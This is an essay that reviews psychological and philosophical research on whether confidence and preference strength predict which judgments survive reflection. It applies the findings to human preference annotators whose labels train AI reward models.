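Miller and Peterson also describe later work by Holbrook and Krosnick, which found that self-reports and observed measures of supposedly the same property were almost uncorrelated. The two kinds of measure predicted different things, such as political activism or how people evaluated candidates. *Individual Differences in Attitude Consistency Over Time* presents an 11-item questionnaire about how stable people think their attitudes generally are. Their scores predicted how stable their attitudes on several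 topics were after a delay.

Confidence and latency are only partly related. In Koriat and Adiv's first round, the correlation between them within each student's answers averaged −0.39, so students tended to be more confident in their faster answers. Across students, the correlation between average confidence and average response time was −0.20 and not statistically significant. A developer therefore can't use recorded response times to identify the more confident annotators.

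### When certainty goes with change

Certainty does not always go with stability. A person is ambivalent about something if she has both favourable and unfavourable reactions to it, and she can still be certain of her view, for instance if she has weighed the matter carefully and concluded that both sides have merit. *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability* (Luttrell, Petty and Briñol, 2020) examined how ambivalence and certainty combine, using a telephone survey that had asked registered voters in Florida about abortion in early 1999 and again that June.

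In two interviews, 418 voters gave their position on abortion as "pro-choice", "pro-life", "neutral" or "don't know", and 75% gave the same answer both times. Another 10% switched sides, and 15% made a smaller change, such as from "pro-life" to "don't know". In the first interview, the voters also said how much they agreed that their views on abortion were "absolutely correct", and how mixed their feelings and beliefs were. The "absolutely correct" question is closer to a measure of correctness than of clarity.

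Certainty had no reliable effect on stability across the whole group. Among voters with relatively unmixed views, each extra point of certainty on the five-point scale reduced the odds of a changed answer by about 31%. Among those with relatively mixed views, it raised the odds by about 13%, but that increase could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.01), so the survey supports the claim that ambivalence weakens the link between certainty and stability.

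In earlier studies of college students' attitudes to organic food, alcohol and the politician Mitt Romney, Luttrell and colleagues found that greater certainty went with more change among highly ambivalent students. The abortion survey did not establish this reversal. Luttrell and colleagues suggest that it may have missed the effect because opinions on abortion rarely change and its four answer categories could not register small shifts. The reversal may also not occur for well-settled opinions.

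Their main explanation resembles Koriat's sampling account. People with mixed views will think of favourable points on one occasion and unfavourable ones on another. If they are certain, they trust whichever reaction they have at the time, so they give a firm answer each time but not always the same one. The effect of certainty depended on whether people reported both favourable and unfavourable reactions to abortion. Feeling torn about it, which the survey measured separately, did not alter the effect.

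Many comparisons of AI responses could have this structure. An annotator may see merit in both a thorough answer and a brief one. After struggling with a vague manual, she may mark the thorough answer "much better" with high confidence. Asked again after a day of long emails, she may mark the brief one "much better" just as confidently. Both labels would be sincere, but her confidence in the first would poorly predict the second.

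Luttrell and colleagues also suggest that certainty may make people more eager to resolve their mixed feelings, so they think further, look for information and settle on one side. A changed answer would then result from reflection. The survey had no question about why voters' answers had changed, so its data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Did people change their answers for reasons?

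Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, investigated how often changed answers reflect a reasoned change of mind. They gave 288 people six moral dilemmas in which a character could save five people by causing another person's death. Participants rated whether the character should do it, on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", and rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognize.

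On average, 14% of participants switched sides of the scale on a given dilemma, ranging from 8% to 20% across dilemmas, and 54% switched on at least one of the six dilemmas. The average switch covered 3.56 points, although a move of two points, from 3 to 5, is enough to change sides. Many of the people who switched had therefore taken a fairly definite position at least once.

The researchers did not measure confidence, but they checked whether people might simply have been surer the second time. If so, ratings that changed but stayed on the same side of the scale should have moved towards its ends. Only 45% of them did, so greater confidence doesn't seem to explain these changes. The researchers then brought back 241 participants for a third session and tested in three ways whether people had changed their judgments for reasons.

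People who reversed a judgment between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of changing their answer by the third, compared with people who gave the same answer twice. Someone who has found a good reason to change her mind should usually stay with the new judgment, whereas noise would produce a difference in this direction. Suppose a person's choices are independent and she picks A 88% of the time. If she switches between the first two sessions, she has a 50% chance of switching again, because she is as likely to have gone from A to B as from B to A. If she gives the same answer twice, her chance of switching next time is only 13%. Some repeated changes could still be reasoned, since a person who keeps thinking about a hard dilemma might find a good argument for each side in turn.

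**Did reflective people change their answers more often?** Participants completed questionnaires on open-minded thinking and on how much they enjoy thinking, and a set of problems that tests whether people check their first intuition. Open-mindedness did not predict reversals. People who enjoyed thinking more reversed slightly more often, while those who did better on the problems reversed slightly less often. These results are weak evidence either way, because the questionnaire on enjoying thinking was not very reliable in this sample, and reflective people may have already considered the main arguments before their first answer and so had less to revise.

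Nearly half of participants (47%) said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them with someone between sessions, and 16% said that this had changed their mind about at least one. The people who reported a change of mind made about 19% of all reversals between the first two sessions. The true share of reasoned reversals could be lower, because the 19% includes every reversal these people made, even on dilemmas they had not reconsidered. It could also be higher, because people don't always notice or remember what changed their mind.

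If the 19% is roughly right, a signal could predict later answers very well and still be useless for predicting the outcome of reflection. Suppose 19 of every 100 reversals come from reasons and 81 from noise. A confidence rating that was low before all of the 81, but no lower than usual before the 19, would appear to predict very well who changes their answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not prompt people to reconsider between sessions, and most did not report thinking about the dilemmas, so the few reasoned changes were mixed in with many more that were not. Prompting everyone to reconsider would produce more reasoned changes to study.

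## Do they predict which judgments change after people reconsider?

Psychologists use the two-response method to make people reconsider their answers. A participant first answers a question as fast as she can and rates how right her answer feels. She then thinks about the same question for as long as she likes and gives a final answer.

A confidence rating can predict which answers people will change without predicting whether the changes will be improvements. Suppose the 20 least confident people out of 100 change their answers. If ten of them move from a wrong answer to the right one and the other ten do the reverse, the ratings would have predicted every change, but the final answers would be no more accurate than the first ones.

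### How a quick answer comes to feel right

Psychologists call the first rating the feeling of rightness. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) distinguishes it from final confidence, a person's more considered view of her last answer. The feeling of rightness arises during or just after the quick answer and depends mostly on how easily that answer came to mind, much less on what the answer was.

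Speed is one source of this feeling of rightness. *Using metacognitive cues to infer others' thinking* summarizes an influential 2011 study by Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook as showing that an answer that comes to mind quickly and easily feels more right, and that the person then feels less need to think further. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (2013) reports the same link between speed and felt rightness when people draw conclusions from "if … then" statements and when they judge probabilities that depend on the sizes of groups.

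If answering quickly partly makes people feel confident, response latency and confidence ratings aren't independent evidence. An annotator who recognizes "Jacob Zuma" at once may both choose that response quickly and feel sure of it because the name is familiar.

Preference datasets that include a confidence question usually collect something closer to final confidence. The annotator reads both responses, may change her mind, and rates only the choice she submits, so the dataset has no record of her first impression. According to Hu and colleagues, the felt rightness of a first answer and final confidence should be positively correlated when a person keeps that answer, but should show little or even negative correlation when she switches. Results about felt rightness therefore apply only partly to these datasets.

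### Felt rightness and changed moral judgments

*Metacognition in moral decisions* (Vega, Mata and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of moral dilemmas that used the two-response method. People gave quick answers, rated how right those answers felt, and then had extra time to reconsider. The ratings predicted both how long people spent reconsidering and whether they changed their answers. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in two further, preregistered studies. When an answer felt less right, people took longer over the second decision and were more likely to reverse the first.

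The feeling of rightness predicts which moral judgments people will change within a few minutes. But it may not reflect anything about the judgment itself, because Hu and colleagues could influence it by changing the language of the dilemmas. In their first study, people decided more slowly, felt less sure of both their first and final answers, and changed their answers more often when they read the dilemmas in a foreign language than in their native one.

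The language did not affect which moral decisions people made overall, possibly because the extra reversals went in both directions and largely cancelled out. If so, reading in a foreign language made people less settled without moving them towards any particular view. The second study's results were more mixed, with effects that depended on people's relative proficiency in the two languages and on the set of dilemmas. Still, an annotator working in her second language might report less confidence than a native speaker and revise more of her choices, even if both see the same merits in the responses.

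Vega and colleagues also found that extreme judgments were faster and felt more right than moderate ones. This was true of both utilitarian judgments, which in a typical dilemma accept harm to one person in order to save several, and deontological judgments, which reject the harm because it breaks a moral rule. Which type of judgment people made did not consistently predict how right it felt.

An extreme judgment is the closest thing in these experiments to a "much better" label. Whether people are less likely to revise extreme judgments has to be measured directly, because it doesn't follow from the findings that extreme judgments feel more right and that people tend to keep judgments that feel right. If extremity had a correlation of 0.5 with felt rightness, and felt rightness had a correlation of 0.5 with keeping an answer, the correlation between extremity and keeping an answer could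 be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. A direct measurement would also have the scale problem that affects repeated margin labels, since an extreme answer has to move further before it counts as a reversal.

### Confident people reconsider less

In the two-response method, people get time to think but don't have to use it. People spent less time rethinking the answers that felt right, and this alone could explain why they changed fewer of them.

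Suppose any judgment has a 30% chance of changing if its holder seriously re-examines it, however sure she was at the start. If people re-examine 60% of the judgments they feel unsure about but only 20% of those they feel sure about, they will change 18% of the unsure judgments and 6% of the sure ones. The feeling of rightness would then strongly predict revision, but only because it predicts which judgments people re-examine.

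In the studies by Vega and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, the confident participants had examined their judgments less, so the results don't show whether confidence predicts which judgments survive reflection or only measures how convinced people are.

Research on logical arguments suggests that people are more likely to look for flaws in an argument when its conclusion seems absurd to them. Bialek and Terbeck (2016), in *Can cognitive psychological research on reasoning enhance the discussion around moral judgments?*, give the example of an argument that all famous musicians take drugs, because famous musicians are creative and so are people who take drugs. The argument is invalid, since two groups can share a trait without overlapping, but someone who finds the conclusion believable will often accept it without checking the logic.

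Bialek and Terbeck describe another explanation of the same results, from Dube and colleagues, in which a believable conclusion makes people readier to say yes without affecting how accurately they reason. If so, people might give confident judgments as much thought as any others but set a lower standard for accepting them. However, people spent less time on answers to moral dilemmas that felt right, which is evidence against this as a full explanation for those dilemmas.

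### Effort in exchange for confidence

Lee and Daunizeau (2021), in *Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making*, offer a model of why people think harder about some choices than others. A person starts with a rough, automatic estimate of how much she values each option. Thinking further has two effects. It makes her more certain of each value, and it moves her estimates up or down in ways she can't foresee, because she doesn't yet know what will occur to her. She chooses the amount of effort, z, that gives the largest value of

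R × (expected confidence) − αz

R is how much being confident in this decision matters to her, and α is the penalty for each unit of effort. Confidence is the probability that the option she chooses is the better one for her.

She can expect to become more confident without knowing which way her estimates will move, because she will choose whichever option ends up ahead. Suppose two options start level, and thinking changes the difference between them by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10. The difference is equally likely to favour either option, but its average size will be about 8, so she can expect a clearer choice than she has now.

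The model predicts that people put the most effort into choices where their confidence could rise the most. Someone who starts at 92% confidence could gain at most eight percentage points, while someone who starts at 64% could gain up to 36.

Thinking can also reverse her initial preference. If d is the initial difference in value and γ is how far a unit of effort tends to move each estimate (expressed as a variance), then

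P(change of mind) = Φ(−d / √(2γz))

| Initial difference d | Typical movement √(2γz) | Chance of changing her mind |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2% |
| 10 | 10 | 16% |
| 10 | 20 | 31% |
| 20 | 10 | 2% |

Value certainty is not a term in this formula, but it affects z. People who are certain of their initial values have less reason to think, so z is smaller and they change their minds less often.

Lee and Daunizeau's model lets the values of the options change as a person thinks, whereas the basic drift-diffusion model keeps them fixed throughout the decision. Under their model, a slow choice may be one that the person has already reconsidered. A developer who gives slow comparisons less weight, on the grounds that people often reverse them, could be underweighting some of the most carefully considered judgments in the dataset.

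#### Testing the model with food

Lee and Daunizeau tested the model on 41 people, who rated how much they liked 148 foods and how certain they were of each rating. To show their certainty, they widened a bar around their rating until it covered every value that seemed plausible. They then chose one food from each of 74 pairs, with no time limit, and reported how confident they were in each choice and how much thought they had given it. Finally, they rated all the foods again.

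The researchers counted a choice as a change of mind if it contradicted the person's first ratings and agreed with her second ratings. The second condition was meant to exclude lapses, such as pressing the wrong key. By this definition, people changed their minds in about 14.5% of choices.

The initial ratings predicted these changes. The table gives standardized effects, all of them statistically significant.

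| | Confidence in the choice | Response time | Change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger initial difference in value | 0.25 | −0.16 | −0.17 |
| Greater initial value certainty | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

This is some evidence that preference intensity and value certainty, recorded before a choice, predict whether people will move away from their first preference, though the effects are small. The experiment doesn't show that confidence in the choice predicts a change of mind, because people reported their confidence after they had finished thinking. In the model, that confidence results from the effort they made.

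Rating errors can also be counted as changes of mind. Suppose someone has always slightly preferred pears to plums but carelessly rates plums higher. She then chooses pears, and later rates pears higher. Her choice meets both conditions for a change of mind, although her preference never changed. Such errors would reverse the order of two foods most often when their values are close, which is also when the model predicts the most changes of mind.

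The researchers call a choice an error if it contradicted the person's first ratings and the second ratings didn't support it either. Errors were only 2.3 percentage points less common than changes of mind, so they made up nearly half of the choices that contradicted the first ratings.

People might also raise their rating of a food because they chose it, to feel better about the decision. Lee and Daunizeau cite brain-imaging studies in which activity during the decision predicted how far people's ratings later spread apart, which suggests that some of the reassessment happens before the choice. They also compared their results with an earlier experiment in which people gave both sets of ratings before choosing. In that experiment, the initial difference in value had a weaker effect on the spread of ratings, so noisy ratings probably don't explain the whole pattern. The comparison concerned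 how far the ratings moved apart, so it doesn't directly show how many changes of mind were real.

The experiment also shows that incentives affect how long people think. In seven choices, participants lost €0.20 from a €5 bonus for every second they took, and they answered faster. In another seven, they knew they would have to eat the food they chose, and they took longer and reported more effort. An annotator paid per comparison has a similar reason to stop early, so her times would be short even on pairs where more thought would have changed her mind.

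### Confidence when there is a right answer

Preferences between foods have no correct answer, so these experiments can't show whether people's changes of mind were improvements. To test that, researchers use problems with correct answers. The best known are in the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles that each suggest a wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

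*Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Mata, 2023) compared people's confidence in right and wrong answers in four studies. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 9. Each study compared puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer with questions that don't. The comparison questions were general knowledge questions in the first two studies, simple arithmetic in the third, and slightly reworded puzzles in the fourth, where the tempting answer was correct.

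| Study | Right answer, tricky question | Wrong answer, tricky question | Right answer, ordinary question | Wrong answer, ordinary question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (59 students) | 8.49 | 6.82 | 7.11 | 4.35 |
| 2 (90 students) | 7.99 | 6.56 | 6.72 | 4.09 |
| 3 (101 people online) | 8.05 | 6.27 | 7.33 | 5.37 |
| 4 (139 students) | 6.86 | 6.27 | 7.05 | 4.17 |

Confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones in every study, even on tricky questions, but it is a much weaker sign of correctness when a wrong answer is tempting. In the fourth study, the confidence gap between right and wrong answers was 2.88 points on ordinary questions and 0.59 on tricky ones. In the first two studies, people were about as confident in their wrong answers to the puzzles as in their right answers to general knowledge questions.

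The fourth study's results allow an estimate of how weighting answers by confidence would affect the share of wrong ones. Students got an average of 3.19 out of ten tricky questions right, so about 68% of their answers were wrong. After weighting, those answers would still have about 66% of the total weight. On the ordinary questions, weighting would reduce the share of wrong answers from about 16% to 10%. These figures are rough because they use average ratings, but they suggest that confidence weighting reduces the influence of careless mistakes far more than that of tempting ones.

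Bialek and Terbeck are more optimistic that people can sense their mistakes. In experiments they describe, people who gave a biased answer were less confident, and took longer, than people who answered a similar question where intuition and logic agreed. They take this as a sign that people sense the conflict even when they fail to resolve it. Confidence was also lower in Mata's fourth study, averaging 6.27 for wrong answers to tricky questions and 7.05 for right answers to ordinary ones. But Mata objects that a slight drop in confidence isn't the same as knowing that one is wrong, and ratings well above the middle of the scale suggest that people don't know.

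The size of the drop matters more to a developer than the disagreement. A drop of less than one point on a nine-point scale would be hard to detect in a single annotator's rating, and it would probably not show up in a field marked low, medium or high.

People become less confident in their answers when they learn of an alternative. Mata describes an earlier experiment in which participants who had answered wrongly became sharply less confident after seeing the correct answer, even though it was presented only as one possible response. In other studies, asking people what different answers others might give was enough to lower their confidence. Their original confidence had therefore depended partly on not having thought of any other answer.

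Comparing two AI responses gives annotators some of this help automatically. The annotator who believes Zuma is still president sees Ramaphosa's name in one of the responses, which may make her check. But if both responses leave out the consideration that would change her mind, such as a risk, nothing on the screen will prompt her to think of it.

Awareness of an alternative can also raise confidence. In the first three studies, people who answered correctly were more confident on tricky questions than on ordinary ones. Mata suggests that they had noticed the tempting answer, rejected it and could verify that they were right. The fourth study did not show this extra confidence. Mata expects awareness of a competing answer to lower confidence when no answer can be verified, as in a moral dilemma.

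If Mata is right, a high confidence rating may mean different things on different comparisons. An annotator who is confident about a factual question may have considered a possible mistake and ruled it out, while one who is confident in choosing between a gentle reply and a blunt one may never have considered the argument for the other reply. The second annotator's confidence is more likely to fall when she hears that argument.

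Mata asked for each answer only once, so the studies show how confidence relates to correctness, but not to improvement after a second look. Together with the two-response results, they suggest that if people mainly re-examine answers that feel wrong, they will tend not to revisit their most tempting mistakes.

### Giving everyone counterarguments

Researchers can make people reconsider to a more similar degree by showing everyone the same objections. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Just wrong?* (2023), in studies of moral dumbfounding, when people maintain a moral judgment although they can't give a reason for it. Participants read about an act, rated it from "morally wrong" (1) to "morally right" (7), and rated their confidence on another seven-point scale. They then saw three counterarguments to common reasons for calling the act wrong. After each one, they said whether they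 still thought the act was wrong and whether they had a reason. Finally, they read a statement defending the act and gave both ratings again.

The studies included 165 students in China, 181 people from India and 253 people mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. The third group judged a man who steals a drug to save his wife, someone who pushes a person off a bridge to save five others, a son who promises his dying mother he will visit her grave every week but breaks the promise, and a family who eat their dog after a car kills it. The percentages below are shares of the whole group, including people who skipped questions.

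| Act | Called it wrong at first | Called it wrong afterwards | Confidence at first | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the drug | 58% | 55% | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Pushing the person | 56% | 51% | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Breaking the promise | 30% | 19% | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Eating the dog | 64% | 62% | 5.8 | 6.0 |

Judgments of the broken promise changed most. They were also the mildest at first, with an average rating of 3.9, almost exactly neutral, but initial confidence was about the same as for the other acts. Mildness would therefore have predicted which judgments changed better than confidence. Four acts are too few to establish this, and the counterarguments may have been better for some acts than for others.

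In the Chinese and Indian groups, average ratings did not change significantly for any of the acts, but individual ratings could still change. When 123 of the Chinese students judged a laboratory assistant who eats meat from a corpse, the number who called it wrong fell from 84 to 80, the number who were neutral rose from 21 to 28, and the number who approved fell from 18 to 15. At least seven people changed their judgment, and many more could have if some changes cancelled out.

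McHugh and colleagues measured confidence at the start, so their design is promising for studying which judgments survive reflection. But testing whether the people who kept their judgments were the ones who had been sure requires linking each person's initial confidence to their final judgment, which group averages can't do. Even a clear link would need careful interpretation, because people can read a counterargument without taking it seriously.

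### When reconsideration has no agreed direction

De Neys (2020) argues in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* that it is a mistake to treat a utilitarian judgment as a correction just because it comes from deliberation. Many psychologists have assumed that they know which way moral judgments should move with more thought. The traditional dual-process account encourages this assumption by attributing deontological judgments to fast, emotional thinking and utilitarian ones to slow deliberation.

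*Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* (Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura, 2022) found movement in the opposite direction. The study asked 119 female students in Japan whether someone should pull a lever to divert a runaway train, which would kill one person and save five. The students first had five seconds to mark an answer on a six-point scale. They then filled in a questionnaire about their reasons, answered again with no time limit, discussed the dilemma for about five minutes in groups of three or four, and answered a third time.

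The share of students who favoured pulling the lever fell from 52.9% (63 students) to 43.7% (52) after deliberation, and then to 37.0% (44) after discussion. As in the dumbfounding studies, these are net changes, so some students may have moved the other way.

The six-point scale recorded how strongly each student felt at the start, from "if anything" to "absolutely". Hashimoto and colleagues could have tested whether strong first judgments were less likely to change, but they report only how the group's answers shifted, with the average falling from 3.43 to 3.15 and then to 2.96.

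Several features of the experiment make the cause of the shift uncertain. Every student answered three times in the same order, and no comparison group answered three times without deliberating. The questionnaire between the first two answers included statements about regret and about being responsible for one person's death, so it may have given some students reasons they hadn't thought of. The discussion groups sometimes included friends, and a student might have moved towards a friend's opinion to avoid disagreement.

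On the questionnaire, students' average unwillingness to take responsibility rose from 4.99 to 5.31 over the experiment, and those who felt it more strongly were less likely to favour pulling the lever. Agreement with moral rules against sacrificing someone had no consistent effect on their answers. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the students were avoiding responsibility, and possibly other people's disapproval, rather than applying a moral principle.

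Whether this makes the later judgments better depends on which reasons are relevant. If the fear of blame is a distraction, the students' five-second answers may have been closer to what they would endorse under better conditions. If taking responsibility for a death is a serious moral matter, the students noticed something important on reflection that they had missed at first.

Other evidence also doesn't support a single direction of change. In 2019, Bago and De Neys applied the two-response method to moral dilemmas, and *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement*, a set of lecture notes, describes their study as some of the most compelling evidence against the traditional account. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their results consistent with the view that utilitarian judgments can be intuitive, meaning that a person can give a utilitarian answer immediately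 and keep it, without having corrected an earlier one.

PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants, in which some people thought about their reasons before judging and others relied on intuition. In all three, those who thought about their reasons were more sensitive to moral norms. This is further evidence against the idea that reasoning simply makes people more willing to break a rule for a good outcome.

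None of these experiments used AI responses, but when annotators compare responses based on values, there is also no agreement on which way their judgments should change. If an annotator comparing two replies to a grieving user first prefers the blunt one and later the gentle one, a developer can record that she changed her mind, but needs some other standard to call the change an improvement.

A person might revise a judgment because it conflicts with her own principles. Bialek and Terbeck describe a pilot study of almost 200 people in which more than 60% were willing to pull the lever in the train dilemma or make a similar sacrifice, but only one would kill a patient to save five others with his organs. In both the lever and organ cases, one person dies to save five. Someone who justifies pulling the lever by saying that five lives matter more than one has a conflict to resolve if she refuses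 to kill the patient. She could accept the killing, give up the principle, or find a difference between the cases that makes both judgments right. Any of these would make her consistent, and her confidence in the original judgments may decide which she chooses.

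## Does a judgment that persists count as one that survived reflection?

The philosopher John Rawls proposed a method, reflective equilibrium, for deciding which judgments to give up when they conflict. A person compares her judgments about particular cases with general principles, revises whichever she finds less credible, and continues until they fit together. Rawls used confidence to help choose the judgments she starts from.

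In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) sets aside judgments "made with hesitation, or in which we have little confidence". Meta similarly trained Llama 3's reward model only on pairs that annotators had marked "better" or "significantly better". If Rawls is right, a developer might hope to collect considered preferences by keeping the strong ones.

### Rawls's conditions

Rawls starts from considered judgments, those in which people's moral capacities are most likely to show without distortion. Besides hesitant judgments, he excludes those people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer, because he thinks all of these are likely to be mistaken or to give too much weight to the person's own interests. He also expects the person judging to have the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly, so low confidence is only one of several warning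 signs.

In an essay from 1951, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls had given a stricter list of conditions, with a reason for each:

| Condition | Rawls's reason |
|---|---|
| The judge will neither suffer for the decision nor gain from it | Fear and partiality get in the way of justice |
| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one | People have had a chance to reflect on familiar problems |
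| The judge has looked into the facts and heard every side | Without the facts, a just decision is a matter of luck |
| The judge feels certain | Judgments that seem confused even to their makers are less worth studying |
| Competent judges decide similar cases the same way, and keep doing so | It is unreasonable to trust a judgment on which competent people disagree |
| The judge has not consciously applied an ethical principle | The judgment could not then be an honest test of that principle |

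Rawls calls the feeling in the fourth row "certitude" and distinguishes it from certainty, which he defines as a logical relation between a claim and its evidence. A confidence rating can only record certitude. The annotator who believes that Zuma is still president of South Africa feels strong certitude, but she hasn't looked into the facts. Giving the same answer every week would show only that her own judgment is stable, and Rawls also wanted stability across competent judges.

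In 1951 Rawls required certitude because he thought it more useful to study judgments that seem right to the people who make them. That reason doesn't imply that the judgments are true. In *A Theory of Justice* he makes the stronger claim that hesitant judgments are likely to be wrong. Mata's puzzle results partly support this claim, but they support it less when a wrong answer is tempting.

Considered judgments are only where reflection starts. Rawls expects a person to revise some of them when she meets an appealing principle, especially if she can explain what led her original judgment astray. He distinguishes two versions of reflection. In the narrow version, she considers only principles that roughly match what she already thinks, and she smooths out irregularities in her judgments. In the wide version, she considers every plausible principle and the philosophical arguments for it, and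 her sense of justice "may or may not undergo a radical shift". Rawls doubts that anyone can complete the wide version, but he considers it the one that matters in moral philosophy.

### Objections to filtering by confidence

Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so any justification for those principles has to appeal to human judgments of some kind. It therefore matters a great deal which judgments a person includes.

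According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Joseph Raz objected that a person's lack of confidence in a judgment is no reason to dismiss it in advance. If the judgment is poor, she will probably reject it later anyway, and removing it early could even make her views more distorted. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who is also faintly drawn to equality and liberty, but has little confidence in those values and only a vague idea of what they involve. Filtering out his low-confidence judgments would discard these values before he could find any principle to support them, and leave the far-right commitments in place.

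T. M. Scanlon defends the filter on more practical grounds. Ideally, a theory would account for all of a person's judgments, but nobody has time for that, so it makes sense to begin with the ones she is sure of. A developer with too many labels to check could reasonably filter them for the same reason, but saving time is no reason to think that the discarded labels were worse.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, would drop the filter. They argue that it can exclude valuable judgments and make reflective equilibrium less able to challenge what a person already believes. She can raise doubts about a hesitant or self-interested judgment during reflection and weigh them against everything else she thinks.

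Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath think that Rawls's conditions admit too many judgments. In their example, which Rechnitzer and Schmidt report, someone calmly, sincerely and confidently judges that morality requires people to kill at random from time to time. This judgment could meet all of the conditions, and it could survive reflection if the person keeps it and adjusts every belief that conflicts with it. Kelly and McGrath contrast this with research on fruit flies, where a scientist who starts with baseless assumptions but properly applies the best methods will have to correct or abandon those assumptions. They conclude that reflective equilibrium needs starting points that are already reasonable, and that something else has to establish which ones are.

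Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that seeming absurd to us doesn't make a judgment indefensible, and that Kelly and McGrath underestimate how demanding the method is. The person has to consider a wide range of arguments and theories, including other people's, and a belief in random killing is very unlikely to survive this. This is a fair defence of the method as an ideal, but it is less reassuring for a developer, because an annotator who spends a few minutes reconsidering a comparison has considered very few of those arguments and theories.

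Another problem arises if confidence helps decide which judgments a person gives up. Suppose an annotator believes, with a confidence of 9 out of 10, that an AI model should never soften bad news. She also makes three judgments about particular replies that conflict with this rule, and her confidence in each is 2. If she gives up whatever has the least total confidence behind it, she will drop the three judgments (a total of 6) and keep the rule (9). If she had given the rule and each of the three judgments equal weight, she would have dropped the rule. Her initial confidence correctly predicts that the rule will survive, but only because she used it to settle the conflict. Rawls doesn't propose this arithmetic, but Rechnitzer and Schmidt describe reflection as making people aware of the weight they give to each commitment. If that weight is just how sure they felt at the start, the outcome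 can't show that their confidence was a good guide.

### Preferences under better information

Other philosophers and economists test a preference by asking what would happen to it under better information. Richard Brandt criticized reflective equilibrium, arguing, as Kelly and McGrath later did, that adjusting beliefs to fit one another justifies them only if some are credible to begin with. In 1979 he proposed his own test, based on a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. A desire is rational if it would survive this procedure or arise from it.

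For Peter Railton, what is good for a person is what an idealized version of her would want her to want. This idealized version has full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. The economist John Harsanyi separated people's "manifest" preferences, which show in their behaviour, from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in a good state of mind for making a rational choice.

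All three would overturn the judgment of the annotator who believes that Zuma is still president, because she lacks a relevant fact. They can differ in other cases. Suppose a doctor comparing two answers about a drug prefers the technical one for herself because she already knows everything in the plain one. On Railton's account, what matters for a patient is what a fully informed version of the patient would want the actual patient to receive. That could easily be the plain answer, since the actual patient may not yet know what it says.

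Brandt's test also shows that a desire's survival doesn't always depend on good reasons. A desire passes if it persists when the person repeatedly confronts the facts, and it might persist because childhood conditioning made it too entrenched to change. Repetition can also remove a desire that the person has no reason to give up. Someone who pictures a plane crash every evening may stop wanting to fly, though she knew all along how rare crashes are.

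Harsanyi also excludes some preferences because of their content. When he works out what is best for society, he leaves out antisocial preferences, such as those that come from envy or malice, even if they are a person's true preferences. An antisocial preference could therefore be strong, stable and fully informed, and he would still not count it.

None of these accounts uses strength as a test. Strength could still be evidence if strong preferences pass their tests more often, which depends on what reflection does to a preference.

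### Refinement or transformation?

One view, called the refinement view here, is that idealized preferences are people's existing preferences with the noise and mistakes removed. Harsanyi's definition fits this view well, since he adds only information, care and a clear head. The annotator who chose the answer about Zuma wanted a correct and concise answer. After learning about Ramaphosa, she still wants one and has only changed her mind about which answer it is.

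The refinement view also explains why the outcome of reflection belongs to the person who reflects. An argument can persuade her only by connecting with something she already accepts. The philosopher Catherine Elgin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that initially credible commitments deserve a presumption in their favour. Without one, a person could reach a coherent set of views by ignoring whatever didn't fit. Some convictions do seem fixed, and Rawls, in a later book, gives the example of Lincoln's remark that if slavery is not wrong, nothing is wrong. On this view, the strength of a preference is evidence of what people would prefer on reflection, because a small mistake can reverse a slight preference more easily than a strong one.

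The other view, which I'll call the transformation view, is that reflection can change the standards by which a person judges, so that idealized preferences differ in kind from existing ones. The encyclopedia describes Michael DePaul's example of a moral conversion, in which someone becomes convinced by the worldview of a thinker such as Marx or Nietzsche and rejects much of what she believed before. Her old judgments were accurate reports of a standard she no longer accepts, so collecting more of them would not have revealed the new one.

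Supporters of the transformation view can add that people's firmest convictions are often the ones they have examined least. Someone may feel sure of a belief that she absorbed in childhood and that everyone around her shares because she has never heard a serious objection to it. If she examines it for the first time, her confidence in it can fall further than her confidence in a judgment she has been unsure about for years.

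The two views overlap more than this suggests. The encyclopedia reports significant agreement that later judgments can override initial ones, with some dispute over whether there should be a weak presumption in favor of the initial ones. Anyone using strength as evidence needs to know how often reflection overturns strong judgments, which depends partly on the kind of mistakes people make.

To illustrate this with a small model, suppose that after full reflection, the difference in value between two answers would follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An annotator reports her first impression of the difference. In one case, every impression includes a random error with a standard deviation of 1. In the other, four in five impressions are accurate, and the rest are shifted up or down by 4 units because of a false belief.

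| Strength of first impression | Chance of reversal, small random errors | Chance of reversal, occasional false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 0.2% |
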